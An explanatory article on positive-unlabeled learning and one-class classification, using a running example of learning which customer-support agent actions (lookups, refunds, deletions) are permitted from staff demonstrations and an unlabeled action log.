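# Positive-unlabeled learning and one-class classification, and their use in judging which agent actions are permitted

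## What learning from positive examples involves

A classifier is a rule that assigns an item to a class based on the item's features. Binary classification has two classes, conventionally called positive and negative, and a learning algorithm usually builds the rule from correctly labeled examples of both. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning and one-class classification are two families of methods for building a classifier without labeled negative examples. PU learning uses known positives and a pool of items whose class is unknown, while one-class classification uses only the known positives.

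Both bear on a practical problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as looking up a record or issuing a payment. An operator who wants to check each proposed action before it runs may have plenty of recordings of the task done properly, and few or none of the things the agent must never do. The recordings, or demonstrations, are then the positive examples, and the class to learn is "actions this agent is permitted to take". (Papers on attack detection often use the word the other way round and call the attack the positive.)

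### Why negative examples go missing

Sometimes no one would think to describe the negative class. Leslie Valiant, widely credited with the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, remarked in 1984 that one may reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed and still prefer not to discuss those of non-elephants. A sample of non-elephants would have to mix giraffes, teaspoons and sonnets in some proportion, and there is no correct proportion. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, quote Valiant's remark as an early motivation for studying learners that receive no negatives. As Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, the learner in Valiant's own first model received only positive examples, could ask whether any particular item belonged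 to the class, and had to produce a rule that accepted nothing outside it.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives an example from molecular biology, using a specialized database of more than 4,000 proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. A biologist asked for examples of proteins that are not involved can only answer "all other proteins". The obvious substitute was a sample from SwissProt, a general protein database, but some of those proteins also belonged in the specialized database, and the goal was to find them. A manual check found that 348 of 4,906 SwissProt records missing from the specialized database, about 7%, belonged in it.

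In other fields the negative class is clear enough, but the records are incomplete. Medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but usually not the diseases a patient doesn't have. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives the example of diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed. Some patients never see a doctor, so a patient without a diagnosis may still have the disease. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that undiagnosed cases also contaminate the supposedly healthy control groups in medical studies. It also gives the example of presence-only data in ecology, which record where someone observed a species. If a place has no record, either the species doesn't live there or nobody looked.

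A record of demonstrations has this second defect. If no demonstrator ever deleted an account, deletion may be forbidden, or no customer may have asked for it. The record also has the first defect to some extent, because the things a support assistant should not do to a company's systems, like non-elephants, have little in common.

### Learning with a pool and without one

*One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) defines the task as learning a classifier from positive examples alone. The classifier draws a boundary around these examples in the hope that it will also separate them from everything else. The one-class support vector machine is a well-known method of this kind. The task differs from outlier detection, where the algorithm must separate normal from abnormal items in an unlabeled mixture of both.

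Positive examples show which points a classifier must accept. Ben-David and colleagues observe that these examples carry no information about the negative region, even though the classifier must avoid accepting too much of it. How far the boundary should extend beyond the examples therefore depends on assumptions from outside the data. Denis reached a similar conclusion much earlier in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* (1998), which showed that learning from positive examples requires extra information about the underlying distribution and defined a model in which unlabeled examples accompany the positive ones.

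The pool in PU learning shows what other items occur, and how often. Elkan and Noto considered methods that ignore the pool inferior for this reason, and added that one-class support vector machines are sensitive to settings that nobody had found a good way to choose. They were writing in 2008 and proposing a competing method, but their first objection does not depend on the software of the time. Discarding relevant data rarely helps, though the objection does not apply to someone who has no pool.

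An unlabeled pool does not supply known negatives, however. According to Bekker and Davis, an item can lack a label either because it is truly negative or because it is a positive that nobody selected for labeling. PU learning tries to separate these two groups, which requires assumptions beyond the data in the labeled positives and the pool.

### A running example

Suppose the operator of a customer-support assistant has logged 1,000 candidate actions. Company policy permits order lookups and small refunds but forbids large refunds and account deletions. The log records the actions but not the policy. Trusted staff have demonstrated 120 of the actions, which are therefore labeled "permitted".

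| Action | True class | Logged | Labeled | Unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | permitted | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Small refund | permitted | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Large refund | forbidden | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Account deletion | forbidden | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |

The second column is there for the reader. A real operator would have the last three columns at most.

Two quantities describe the situation. The class prior, written π, is the share of positives in the population on which the classifier will be used. Here 600 of 1,000 actions are permitted, so π = 0.6. The label frequency, written c, is the share of all positives that carry a label: 120 of 600, so c = 0.2. (Notation varies. Bekker and Davis write α for the class prior, and Liu and colleagues use π for the share of negatives, which would be 0.4 here.)

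In a log like this one the two quantities are tied together, because the share of all items that carry a label is the product of the two:

share labeled = π × c = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The operator can count the 12% directly. Dividing 0.12 by a trustworthy value of π gives the label frequency c, and dividing it by a trustworthy value of c gives π. The count alone determines neither, because it is equally consistent with a policy that permits 60% of actions, of which staff demonstrated a fifth, a policy that permits every action, with c = 0.12, and a policy that permits only the 120 labeled actions, with c = 1.

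### One sample or two

The labels in the example could have come about in two ways, and the arithmetic differs between them.

Suppose that supervisors went through the log itself and marked 120 permitted actions in it. This is the one-sample setting, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario. Someone draws one sample from the population, some of its positives receive labels, and whatever remains forms the unlabeled pool. Labeling takes permitted actions out of the pool and never forbidden ones, so the remainder is poorer in permitted actions than the population was. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the share of positives that is left:

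(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 0.545

The table gives the same answer: 480 of the 880 unlabeled actions are permitted, or 54.5%.

Now suppose that staff recorded 120 demonstrations on a separate training system, and the log of 1,000 actions comes from the live service. This is the two-sample setting, also called the case-control scenario. The positives and the pool are independent samples. The pool is the whole log, and 60% of it is permitted.

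The number of labels also means something different in each setting. In the one-sample setting, the share of actions that carry a label, 12%, depends on both the population and the labeling. In the two-sample setting, the ratio of 120 demonstrations to 1,000 logged actions reflects how many demonstrations the staff had time to record. Together, the two collections contain 720 permitted actions, 120 of them labeled, so the label frequency is 16.7%. Another 120 demonstrations would raise it to 28.6% even if the policy and the traffic stayed the same. Elkan and Noto conclude that the one-sample setting provides strictly more information.

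Whether the data come from one sample or two affects results. Wang and colleagues compared PU algorithms and found that those designed for two samples perform significantly worse on one-sample data unless adapted. They also found that published comparisons mostly use one-sample data, which puts two-sample methods at an unfair disadvantage. In the running example, an engineer who treated the 880 unlabeled actions as a representative sample of traffic would expect 528 of them to be permitted, when only 480 are. The error grows with the label frequency. If the supervisors had marked half of the permitted actions, only 300 of the remaining 700 would be permitted, or 43%, but the engineer would still assume 60%.

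A real project can have features of both settings. Elkan and Noto collected their labeled proteins and their SwissProt sample separately, as in the two-sample setting, but they meant to run the classifier on all of SwissProt, including the labeled proteins, as in the one-sample setting. They applied one-sample methods to the training data anyway, and the methods worked well.

### Why unlabeled items cannot stand in for negatives

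In the example, marking all 880 unlabeled actions as forbidden and training an ordinary classifier on them would mean training on 480 wrong labels. This labeling follows the closed-world assumption from work on knowledge bases, under which any statement missing from the base counts as false. Bekker and Davis say the assumption is popular because it lets people use standard methods unchanged, but they set it aside as obviously untrue.

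One might still expect a good algorithm to average out the errors. It will not, because they all point in one direction. The classifier trained this way estimates the chance that an action has a label, which is a different quantity from the chance that the action is permitted. Elkan and Noto derived the relation between the two. Let x stand for the features of an action, let y = 1 mean that the action is permitted, and let s = 1 mean that it carries a label. Only permitted actions ever receive labels, so a labeled action has to pass two hurdles. It must be permitted, and someone must have selected it. If every permitted action had the same chance c of selection (the condition known as "selected completely at random", or SCAR), then

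Pr(s = 1 | x) = c × Pr(y = 1 | x)

The right-hand side is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for an order lookup, which is certainly permitted, and also 0.2 for a small refund. It is 0 for a large refund or an account deletion. A model that fits the data perfectly outputs these values, and no action can score above 0.2.

The customary cutoff accepts an action if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.5. With that cutoff, the perfect model refuses all 1,000 actions, so it makes no false permits (forbidden actions accepted) and 600 false refusals (permitted actions rejected). A larger log would not help, because with the same label frequency the scores would settle on the same 0.2. A routine accuracy check against the training labels would not reveal the problem either, because refusing everything matches those labels for 880 of the 1,000 actions, even though it matches the company's policy for only 400.

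The scores still rank every permitted action above every forbidden one, and only their scale is off. Dividing each score by c corrects the scale. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.5c, which here is 0.1, gives the same classifications without changing the scores. Elkan and Noto tested the correction on 500 artificial positives and 1,000 negatives, with a fifth of the positives labeled. They estimated c as 0.1928 from a validation set with only 20 labeled examples, against a true value of 0.2. The corrected classifier agreed closely with one trained on complete labels wherever both classes had many data points.

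The damage from the shortcut depends on the label frequency, c. In the protein data c was 0.876, so the proper cutoff was about 0.44, and leaving it at 0.5 would probably have done little harm. Demonstrations are likely to cover a much smaller share of what a working assistant is permitted to do, and leaving the cutoff at 0.5 would then cause severe errors.

### The order of the work

The first step is to determine whether a relevant unlabeled pool exists, meaning one drawn from the population on which the classifier will run. The assistant's own log qualifies, but a log from another company's assistant probably doesn't, however large it is, because its customers and mix of requests are different.

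In the example, the 120 demonstrations include no large refund, but that alone doesn't show whether large refunds are forbidden or just rare. The log shows that they are common, making up 250 of 1,000 actions, and that none of them is labeled. If large refunds were permitted and the labels had been assigned at random among permitted actions, the chance of all 120 labels missing them would be less than one in a billion billion. An operator without the log cannot make that argument and has to decide how far a new action may differ from the demonstrated ones before the classifier refuses it.

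An operator, with or without a pool, must first establish whether positive examples could determine the class, however many there are. The operator must then ask how the labeled positives were selected, since the argument about large refunds fails if staff simply avoided demonstrating them. An operator with a pool then estimates the share of positives in it and trains a classifier on the positives and the pool together. An operator without one skips the estimate and draws a boundary around the positives. Both must then choose a threshold and test the result without negative examples.

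## Deciding whether positive examples can settle the concept at all

Suppose the company's refund policy depends only on the amount and the hour of day, and the operator does not know the limits. Whether demonstrations could reveal them depends on which rules the operator is willing to consider. Learning theorists call this collection of rules the hypothesis class, and they treat each rule as the set of items it accepts. One possible class contains every rule that allows refunds between two given amounts and between two given hours. Each of these rules is a box on a chart of amount against hour.

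The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can divide in every possible way. Boxes can do this for four points arranged in a diamond, since for each of the 16 subsets, some box contains that subset and leaves out the rest. They can't do it for any five points, because a box that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the fifth. The VC dimension of boxes is therefore 4.

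A learner that sees both permitted and forbidden examples can meet the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard if and only if the VC dimension of the class of rules is finite. The standard requires that, for any error rate ε and any failure probability δ, some number of examples, fixed in advance, brings the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. That number must be enough whichever rule in the class is the true one and whatever the mix of traffic. A learner that sees only permitted examples has to meet the same standard, and false permits count toward its error.

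### The closure rule

After a few demonstrations, many rules in the class may still be consistent with them, meaning that they accept every demonstrated action. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is one of these, so any action that all the consistent rules accept is permitted. The set of such actions is the closure of the demonstrations. The closure rule accepts the actions in this set and refuses all others, so it makes no false permits as long as the true rule is in the class.

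For boxes, the closure is the smallest box around the demonstrations. Suppose staff refunded $12 at 10:00, $45 at 14:00 and $30 at 16:00. Every box that contains these three refunds also contains a $20 refund at 15:00, so the closure rule accepts it. A $60 refund at 15:00 lies inside only some of those boxes, so the rule refuses it, perhaps wrongly.

These false refusals become rarer as demonstrations accumulate. In the running example, staff demonstrated 40 small refunds. If the next permitted refund comes from the same source, it falls outside the box only if it is larger, smaller, earlier or later than all 40. By symmetry, each of these has at most a 1 in 41 chance, so the probability that the closure rule wrongly refuses the refund is at most 4/41, or about 10%. With 400 demonstrations, this bound falls to about 1%.

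The method works because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists other classes with this property, which learning theorists call intersection-closed. One consists of logical rules that join short either-or conditions with "and", as written policies often do. An example is "the amount is under $50 or a manager approved it, and the parcel is lost or returned".

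*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) explains that, for an intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension d, the closure rule needs only the optimal number of examples, proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, even though it ignores any negative examples it receives. Steve Hanneke proved this in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), closing a gap left by earlier analyses.

All of this depends on the true rule belonging to the class. Suppose the policy permits refunds up to $50 by day but only up to $20 after 20:00. The permitted region is then L-shaped, not a box. Given demonstrations of $45 at 14:00 and $15 at 23:00, the closure rule produces a box that also contains $45 at 23:00, so it would accept a refund that the policy forbids. No number of further demonstrations would correct this mistake.

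### Where positive examples fail

Now suppose the policy gives each refund a score, such as the amount plus $5 for every hour after noon, and permits the refund if its score is below a limit. The operator knows neither the weights nor the limit. Each candidate rule accepts everything on one side of a straight line on the chart, so the class consists of half-planes. Their VC dimension is 3, which is lower than that of boxes. A learner can easily learn half-planes from positive and negative examples together, but cannot learn them from positive examples alone.

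The overlap of many half-planes is a polygon, and the closure of a set of demonstrations is the smallest convex shape around them. If 1,000 permitted refunds are spaced evenly around a circle on the chart, a line can separate any one of them from the other 999. An undemonstrated refund therefore always lies outside the closure, and after 40 demonstrations the closure rule still refuses the other 960. Polygons can also pick out any subset of the 1,000 by cutting off the other points one at a time. The same is true for any number of points on a circle, so the VC dimension of the finite intersections of half-planes is infinite.

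A class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the finite intersections of its members have finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this result to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus. If this condition holds, the closure rule succeeds. The theorem concerns improper learners, which may return a rule from outside the class, as the closure rule does when it returns a polygon.

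If the condition fails, even a bolder learner can't do better than the closure rule, because the same demonstrations fit policies that require opposite behavior. In one world the policy permits all 1,000 refunds on the circle, and each is equally common. In another it forbids one of them, and half of all requests are for that one, with the rest spread equally over the other 999. In both worlds the 40 demonstrations are drawn at random from the permitted refunds, and even in the first world there is about a 96% chance that they don't include the refund forbidden in the second. To do well in the first world, a learner must accept most of the refunds that nobody demonstrated. It will then probably accept the forbidden one in the second world and get about half of all requests wrong. More demonstrations don't help, because the same example can be built with more refunds on the circle.

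The argument places refunds on a circle to make learning difficult, and real refunds don't follow that pattern. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes the classical results as largely negative, with almost no interesting class learnable. It also cites algorithms that learn half-spaces (half-planes in any number of dimensions) and other classes from positives, usually by assuming that the overall distribution is Gaussian or uniform. Demonstrations can't show whether customer requests fit such an assumption, so an operator would need some other reason to believe it.

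Hanneke and colleagues showed that half-spaces also become learnable, with no false permits, if the learner can ask about particular items, as in Valiant's first model. The number of questions grows only slowly as the required error rate falls. But some classes remain unlearnable even with questions. Suppose there are infinitely many possible actions, and the policy permits either all of them or all but one. This class of policies has a VC dimension of only 1, yet it is unlearnable under Valiant's requirement of no false permits, because each question clears one action and infinitely many others could still be the exception. A supervisor who answers an agent's questions is therefore most useful when the policy is structured so that one answer settles many cases.

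In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a weaker standard of success. The learner receives positive examples one at a time, every member of the class appears at some point, and the learner must eventually settle on the right answer. Gold found that no learner can do this for a collection containing every finite set and at least one infinite set. If the learner ever settles on the infinite set, the examples so far also fit a finite set, and the stream might only repeat them from then on. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed in Gold's framework can depend on the true answer and on the order of presentation. So even where a learner can meet Gold's standard, an operator would not know when to stop collecting demonstrations.

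### When the learner must return a rule from the class

A company's policy software might support only rules of a certain form. The learner must then be proper, meaning that it returns a rule from the hypothesis class. In ordinary PAC learning, this restriction doesn't change which classes are learnable. With positive examples alone, it matters even for a class of two rules, one accepting items 0 and 1 and the other accepting items 0 and 2. After seeing only item 0, an improper learner can accept only that item. A proper learner must also accept either 1 or 2, and the one it picks might be forbidden and make up half the items it has to judge.

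Natarajan showed in 1987 that the closure rule is a proper learner if the VC dimension is finite and the closure always belongs to the class. He also proved that the closure must always belong to the class if the learner is allowed no false permits, and conjectured that this is still necessary if a few are allowed. Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2026 with the class consisting of {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, i}, where i is a whole number and at least 3.

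Suppose the sample contains only 1s and 2s, with many of each. The closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. The answer must have the form {1, 2, i}, where i is so rare that it hasn't appeared. The learner can pick a number at random from a list of 100 and return it together with 1 and 2. Leaving out the true i causes few errors, since i is rare, and any particular forbidden number has at most a 1% chance of being included. The expected share of false permits is then at most 1% however the traffic is distributed, and a longer list reduces it further. If the sample is almost all 1s or almost all 2s, the learner returns {1} or {2}, and if a third number appears, that number identifies the set. The class is properly learnable although the closure lies outside it, which contradicts the conjecture.

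Their general condition, uniform exterior separability, captures what made the random choice safe. For every tolerance η, there must be one list length that works for all samples. For each sample, it must be possible to list that many consistent rules from the class so that every point outside the closure appears in at most a fraction η of them. With η at 1%, the sets {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 102} form such a list. The two-rule class fails because, in any list of its rules, either item 1 or item 2 appears in at least half of them. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it has finite VC dimension and satisfies this condition.

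Some classes that meet the condition require a learner that can make random choices. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, showed that whether a learner without random choices exists can be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. This happens only on extremely large infinite domains. On any countable domain, which includes everything a computer could log, a class that meets the condition has such a learner if and only if the closure of each single point also belongs to the class.

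The random choice means that the learner, by design, permits an action that no one demonstrated. The guarantee covers how often such permits cause errors in traffic, but not how much damage one of them could do. An operator worried about account deletions would have good reason to prefer Valiant's stricter requirement, or to let the learner return a rule from outside the class.

### What an unlabeled pool adds

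With a pool, the learner can choose sensibly among the consistent rules. Bing Liu and colleagues proposed in 2002 choosing the rule that accepts the fewest items in the pool. In the circle example, a consistent half-plane can cut off refunds in only one gap between neighboring demonstrations. If all 1,000 refunds are permitted and equally common, the learner cuts off the longest gap. With 40 random demonstrations, it then refuses about 11% of the refunds on average, compared with 96% under the closure rule. If one forbidden refund makes up half the pool, the learner cuts off the gap containing it, because that excludes at least half the pool, and wrongly refuses only the other refunds in that gap.

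The method works for every class of finite VC dimension, and a short calculation shows why. For any rule, the accepted share of traffic equals the class prior π, minus the false refusals, plus the false permits. Rearranged, this gives

false permits − false refusals = share accepted − π

The true rule accepts a share π of actions and is consistent with the demonstrations, so the chosen rule, which can be found without knowing π, accepts no more than about that share. Its false permits therefore cannot exceed its false refusals by more than sampling error. With enough demonstrations, every consistent rule makes few false refusals, so the chosen rule makes few errors of either kind. Suppose the chosen rule wrongly refuses 30 of the 600 permitted actions in the log of 1,000. It then accepts 570 permitted actions and at most 600 actions in total, so it accepts at most 30 forbidden ones.

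The pool must resemble live traffic for this to work. An old log might contain many requests about a discontinued product. The half-plane that accepts the least of such a log may use its single boundary to exclude those requests, leaving common forbidden actions on the permitted side. Lee and colleagues proved that learning remains possible if, for example, every kind of action appears in the pool at a rate that is at least some known fraction of its live rate. A pool that is half live traffic satisfies this with a fraction of one half. Their method repeats the search in rounds, each time keeping only the unlabeled items on which the previous rule might still be wrong, and accepts only what all the rounds accept. It needs more examples as the known fraction shrinks, and the operator must have some basis for stating that fraction.

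### How many examples it takes

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, worked out how many demonstrations and unlabeled items the method needs. Their basic result assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right, that the pool is an independent sample of live traffic, and that the demonstrations are a random sample of all permitted actions (the SCAR condition). It then suffices to have a number of demonstrations, and a number of unlabeled items, each proportional to

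(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Because the proportionality constant is unspecified, an operator can't use the formula to determine whether 120 demonstrations are enough, only that halving the error takes a little more than twice as many. No method can manage with far fewer demonstrations, since any class with a VC dimension of at least 2 requires a number proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The lower bound for the pool depends on the class's claw number, the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of points where the class can leave out any h points and accept the rest. For half-planes it is 1, because a line can cut off any single point from a set on a circle, but there is no large set from which a line can cut off every pair. For boxes it is 0. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that the claw number is at least 1 exactly when the class's finite intersections have infinite VC dimension.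 Positive examples alone cannot settle such classes, and the pool for them must grow in proportion to 1/ε as well.

The operator needs more demonstrations if the ones staff provide underrepresent some permitted actions. If every relevant group of permitted actions appears among the demonstrations at no less than a fraction r of its natural rate, the operator needs roughly 1/r times as many. For example, a group demonstrated at a tenth of its natural rate raises the number needed about tenfold. If staff never demonstrate a relevant group, r is zero and the bound gives no finite number.

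Demonstrations staged on a training system can also contain situations that never arise in live traffic. Mansouri and Ben-David showed that in this case even a class of VC dimension 1 can require a number of examples that grows with the number of possible items, unless the operator makes further assumptions about how smoothly the policy varies.

The least certain assumption is that some rule in the class is exactly right. Without it, the required numbers of examples grow with 1/ε² even if the operator knows π. If the operator doesn't know π, no amount of data guarantees an error close to that of the best rule in the class. The proof uses a single kind of request that looks the same every time. The policy permits it either 10% or 90% of the time, depending on something the log doesn't record. The demonstrations and the pool look identical in both cases, but the right decision is to refuse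 at 10% and accept at 90%. In general, the best possible guarantee is the best rule's error times the ratio of the larger of π and 1 − π to the smaller. In the running example this ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so if the best rule errs on 5% of actions, the guarantee is 7.5%. If the policy permitted 90% of actions, the ratio would be 9.

Operators can reduce the labeling work by choosing which actions to ask about. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyzes a learner that chooses which items in the pool to send to a reviewer. The reviewer confirms a permitted action with some fixed probability and otherwise gives no answer. Forbidden actions never get an answer. If the learner sends only items on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, the number of requests grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate.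 Reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% then takes about three times as many requests, compared with about a hundred times as many labels if items are chosen at random. The number of requests also rises as the reviewer answers less often, and with the disagreement coefficient, which reflects how widely nearly correct rules can differ.

The result again assumes that the class contains the true rule and that no exact item recurs with positive probability. A support assistant's log violates the second assumption, because many order lookups are identical. If the reviewer gives no answer about a very common action, the learner may be unable to learn anything more about it. Mansouri and colleagues list this case as an open problem.

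### What the size of a rule implies

The closure rule treats every consistent rule as equally possible, however broad it is. A Bayesian learner instead gives each rule a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of seeing these particular examples if the rule were true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the examples are drawn uniformly at random from the permitted items, a rule that permits |h| items gives n examples that fit it a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. Each example that fits both a narrower and a broader rule therefore makes the narrower one more probable relative to the broader one, which psychologists call the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for it in diverse data on how people generalize.

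Suppose staff demonstrate three refunds, all under $50, and the operator is deciding between the rules "up to $50" and "up to $500". If the amounts come uniformly from the permitted range, the likelihoods are (1/50)³ and (1/500)³, and the evidence favors the lower limit by 1,000 to 1. An operator who initially thought the higher limit ten times as likely would still favor the lower one by 100 to 1.

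To decide on a new item, the learner adds up the probabilities of the rules that accept it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes this step as hypothesis averaging. Suppose the operator considers every possible limit, with a prior inversely proportional to the limit, and the largest of the three demonstrated refunds was $45. The probability that the policy permits a $60 refund is then (45/60)³, or 42%. If the largest of 40 demonstrated refunds were still $45, the probability would be about 1 in 100,000. The Bayesian learner accepts more than the closure rule does at the start, but moves toward that rule as demonstrations accumulate.

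The comparison should use how often each kind of refund occurs, because real refund amounts are not uniformly distributed. The log contains 200 small refunds and 250 large ones. If the policy permitted both, 44% of permitted refunds would be small, so three small ones in a row would favor the narrower rule by only (450/200)³, or about 11 to 1.

Both figures assume that the permitted set determined which examples could appear. *A Bayesian Approach to the Naming Game Model* (2019) calls this assumption, known as strong sampling, crucial to the framework's validity. Suppose instead that the training system held only orders under $50. Staff would have demonstrated the same three refunds whether the limit was $50 or $500, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and would remain so after a thousand such demonstrations.

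## Checking how the labeled positives were selected

To learn anything from which actions carry labels, an operator has to know, or assume, how the labels got there. The simplest assumption is SCAR, under which every permitted action has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever its features x:

Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c

Under SCAR, the labeled actions (s = 1) are a random sample of all permitted actions (y = 1), so the two groups have the same mix of features. In the running example, lookups make up two thirds of each group.

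Dividing a classifier's scores by c is valid only because of this match. The match also lets an operator measure recall, the share of permitted actions that a classifier accepts, without complete labels. If the classifier accepts 90% of labeled actions kept out of training, it accepts about 90% of all permitted actions. Bekker and Davis consider SCAR often reasonable for two-sample data, but it can fail, as in their example of predicting socioeconomic status from health records. Someone who collects positives from clinics in wealthy neighborhoods would miss wealthy people who live elsewhere.

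### When the chance of a label varies

The "selected at random" assumption, or SAR, lets the chance of a label depend on the features of the item. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call this chance the propensity score:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

The label frequency c is then the average of e(x) over all positives. For example, the chance that a sick patient has a diagnosis on record depends on how severe the symptoms are. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from security, where the positive class is malicious traffic and public blocklists tend to contain the well-known kinds.

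Uneven labeling does no harm if enough of the positives are labeled. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2022) cites a condition under which even the naive classifier, which treats every unlabeled item as negative, approaches the best possible rule. Every item that is more likely positive than not must have a propensity of at least 1/(2 Pr(y = 1 | x)). This threshold is never below one half, and few collections of demonstrations will come close to meeting it.

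Another possible assumption is that, among positive items, those with a higher probability of being positive are more likely to be labeled. For instance, diseases with more symptoms are easier to diagnose. Formally, e(x) rises with the "probabilistic gap" Pr(y = 1 | x) − Pr(y = 0 | x). The naive classifier estimates Pr(s = 1 | x), which equals e(x) × Pr(y = 1 | x). Both factors rise together, so the classifier's scores rank items correctly, but they don't show where to set the cutoff.

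This condition doesn't help in the running example. Lookups and small refunds are both certainly permitted, so they have the same gap and must have the same propensity. Wherever the features determine the class, the condition requires all positives to be equally likely to be labeled, as SCAR does. If demonstrators prefer to show difficult cases, the true relationship may also be the reverse of what the condition assumes.

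### Two companies with the same log

Suppose staff had placed all 120 labels on order lookups, so that 30% of lookups were labeled and nothing else was. Estimators of the class prior, which the next section describes, typically treat the region where labels are densest as entirely positive. Here they would estimate a label frequency of 0.3 and a class prior of 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, but the true values are 0.2 and 0.6. A method that assumes SCAR would then divide its scores by 0.3, giving lookups a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. The classifier would refuse all 200 small refunds, which are a third of the actions the policy permits.

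Held-out labels would not expose the mistake, because they are all lookups and the classifier accepts every one. Its recall therefore appears to be 100% when it is really 67%. An operator who repeated the earlier argument about large refunds, which depends on random selection, would be almost certain that the policy forbids small refunds.

At another company, the policy does forbid them, and staff labeled a random 30% of lookups. SCAR holds there, and the same estimates are correct.

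| Action | Logged | Labeled | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 400 | 120 | permitted, e = 0.3 | permitted, e = 0.3 |
| Small refund | 200 | 0 | permitted, e = 0 | forbidden |
| Large refund | 250 | 0 | forbidden | forbidden |
| Account deletion | 150 | 0 | forbidden | forbidden |

An algorithm receives only the logged and labeled columns, so it must treat small refunds the same way at both companies. If it accepts them all, it makes no errors on them at the first company but 200 false permits at the second. If it refuses them all, it makes 200 false refusals at the first. If it accepts some and refuses the rest, the errors at the two companies still add up to 200. A longer log would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes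 the general problem that a low chance of being positive and a low chance of being labeled explain an unlabeled item equally well.

The ambiguity remains even when staff label a few small refunds. Suppose they labeled 100 lookups (25%) and 20 small refunds (10%). The policy may permit every small refund, with staff labeling them less often, or staff may have labeled a quarter of everything permitted, with the policy permitting only 80 of the 200 small refunds based on something the log omits. A SCAR method assumes the second, gives each small refund a probability of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and refuses them all. If every small refund is permitted, random selection would put about 40 of the 120 labels on small refunds, and the method would refuse them all if fewer than 24 of the labels fell there.

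A method can also err by accepting forbidden actions. Suppose all the labels are on lookups, but the operator knows that π is 0.6 and sets a SCAR method to accept 60% of the log. After accepting the lookups, the method must choose 200 more actions from 600 that all score zero. If it picks at random, it accepts about 67 small refunds and 133 forbidden actions. Bekker and colleagues attributed the sometimes worse performance of SCAR methods than the naive classifier on unevenly labeled data to this kind of error.

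### Testing for random selection

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposed a statistical test of SCAR. Its null hypothesis is that labeled positives have the same feature distribution as all positives. Because the positives among the unlabeled items are unknown, the test first approximates the positive class. It trains a classifier to predict which items are labeled, ranks the unlabeled items by score, and adds the top ones to the labeled items until the set reaches the size implied by the class prior.

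The test then assigns artificial labels at random within this set, at the rate that the real labels imply, and measures how much the artificially labeled items differ from the whole set. In the experiments, it did this 300 times. The test rejects SCAR if fewer than 5% of the artificial labelings differ from the set at least as much as the real labeling does.

Teisseyre and colleagues compared four measures of difference on seven data sets. Two kept the false-alarm rate within 5% on all seven. The one they recommend, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, finds the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions for each feature and sums these gaps across features. The other trains a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. The remaining two measures exceeded 5% on two and three data sets, respectively, and one of them rejected SCAR every time on banknote data for which SCAR was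 true.

Passing the test is weak evidence of random selection, because the test's power, its chance of detecting a real bias, varied widely and was sometimes low. In one series of experiments, the chance of a label rose with a single feature, from 27% at a value of −1 to 73% at a value of 1. The recommended measure detected this bias in 24% of runs on one breast cancer data set, 91% on another and 100% on the banknote data. In a second series, the chance of a label rose with a weighted sum of features that predicted the positive class. On image-segmentation data, the measure detected the weaker of two biases in 6% of runs, barely above the false-alarm rate, and a bias twice as strong in 30%.

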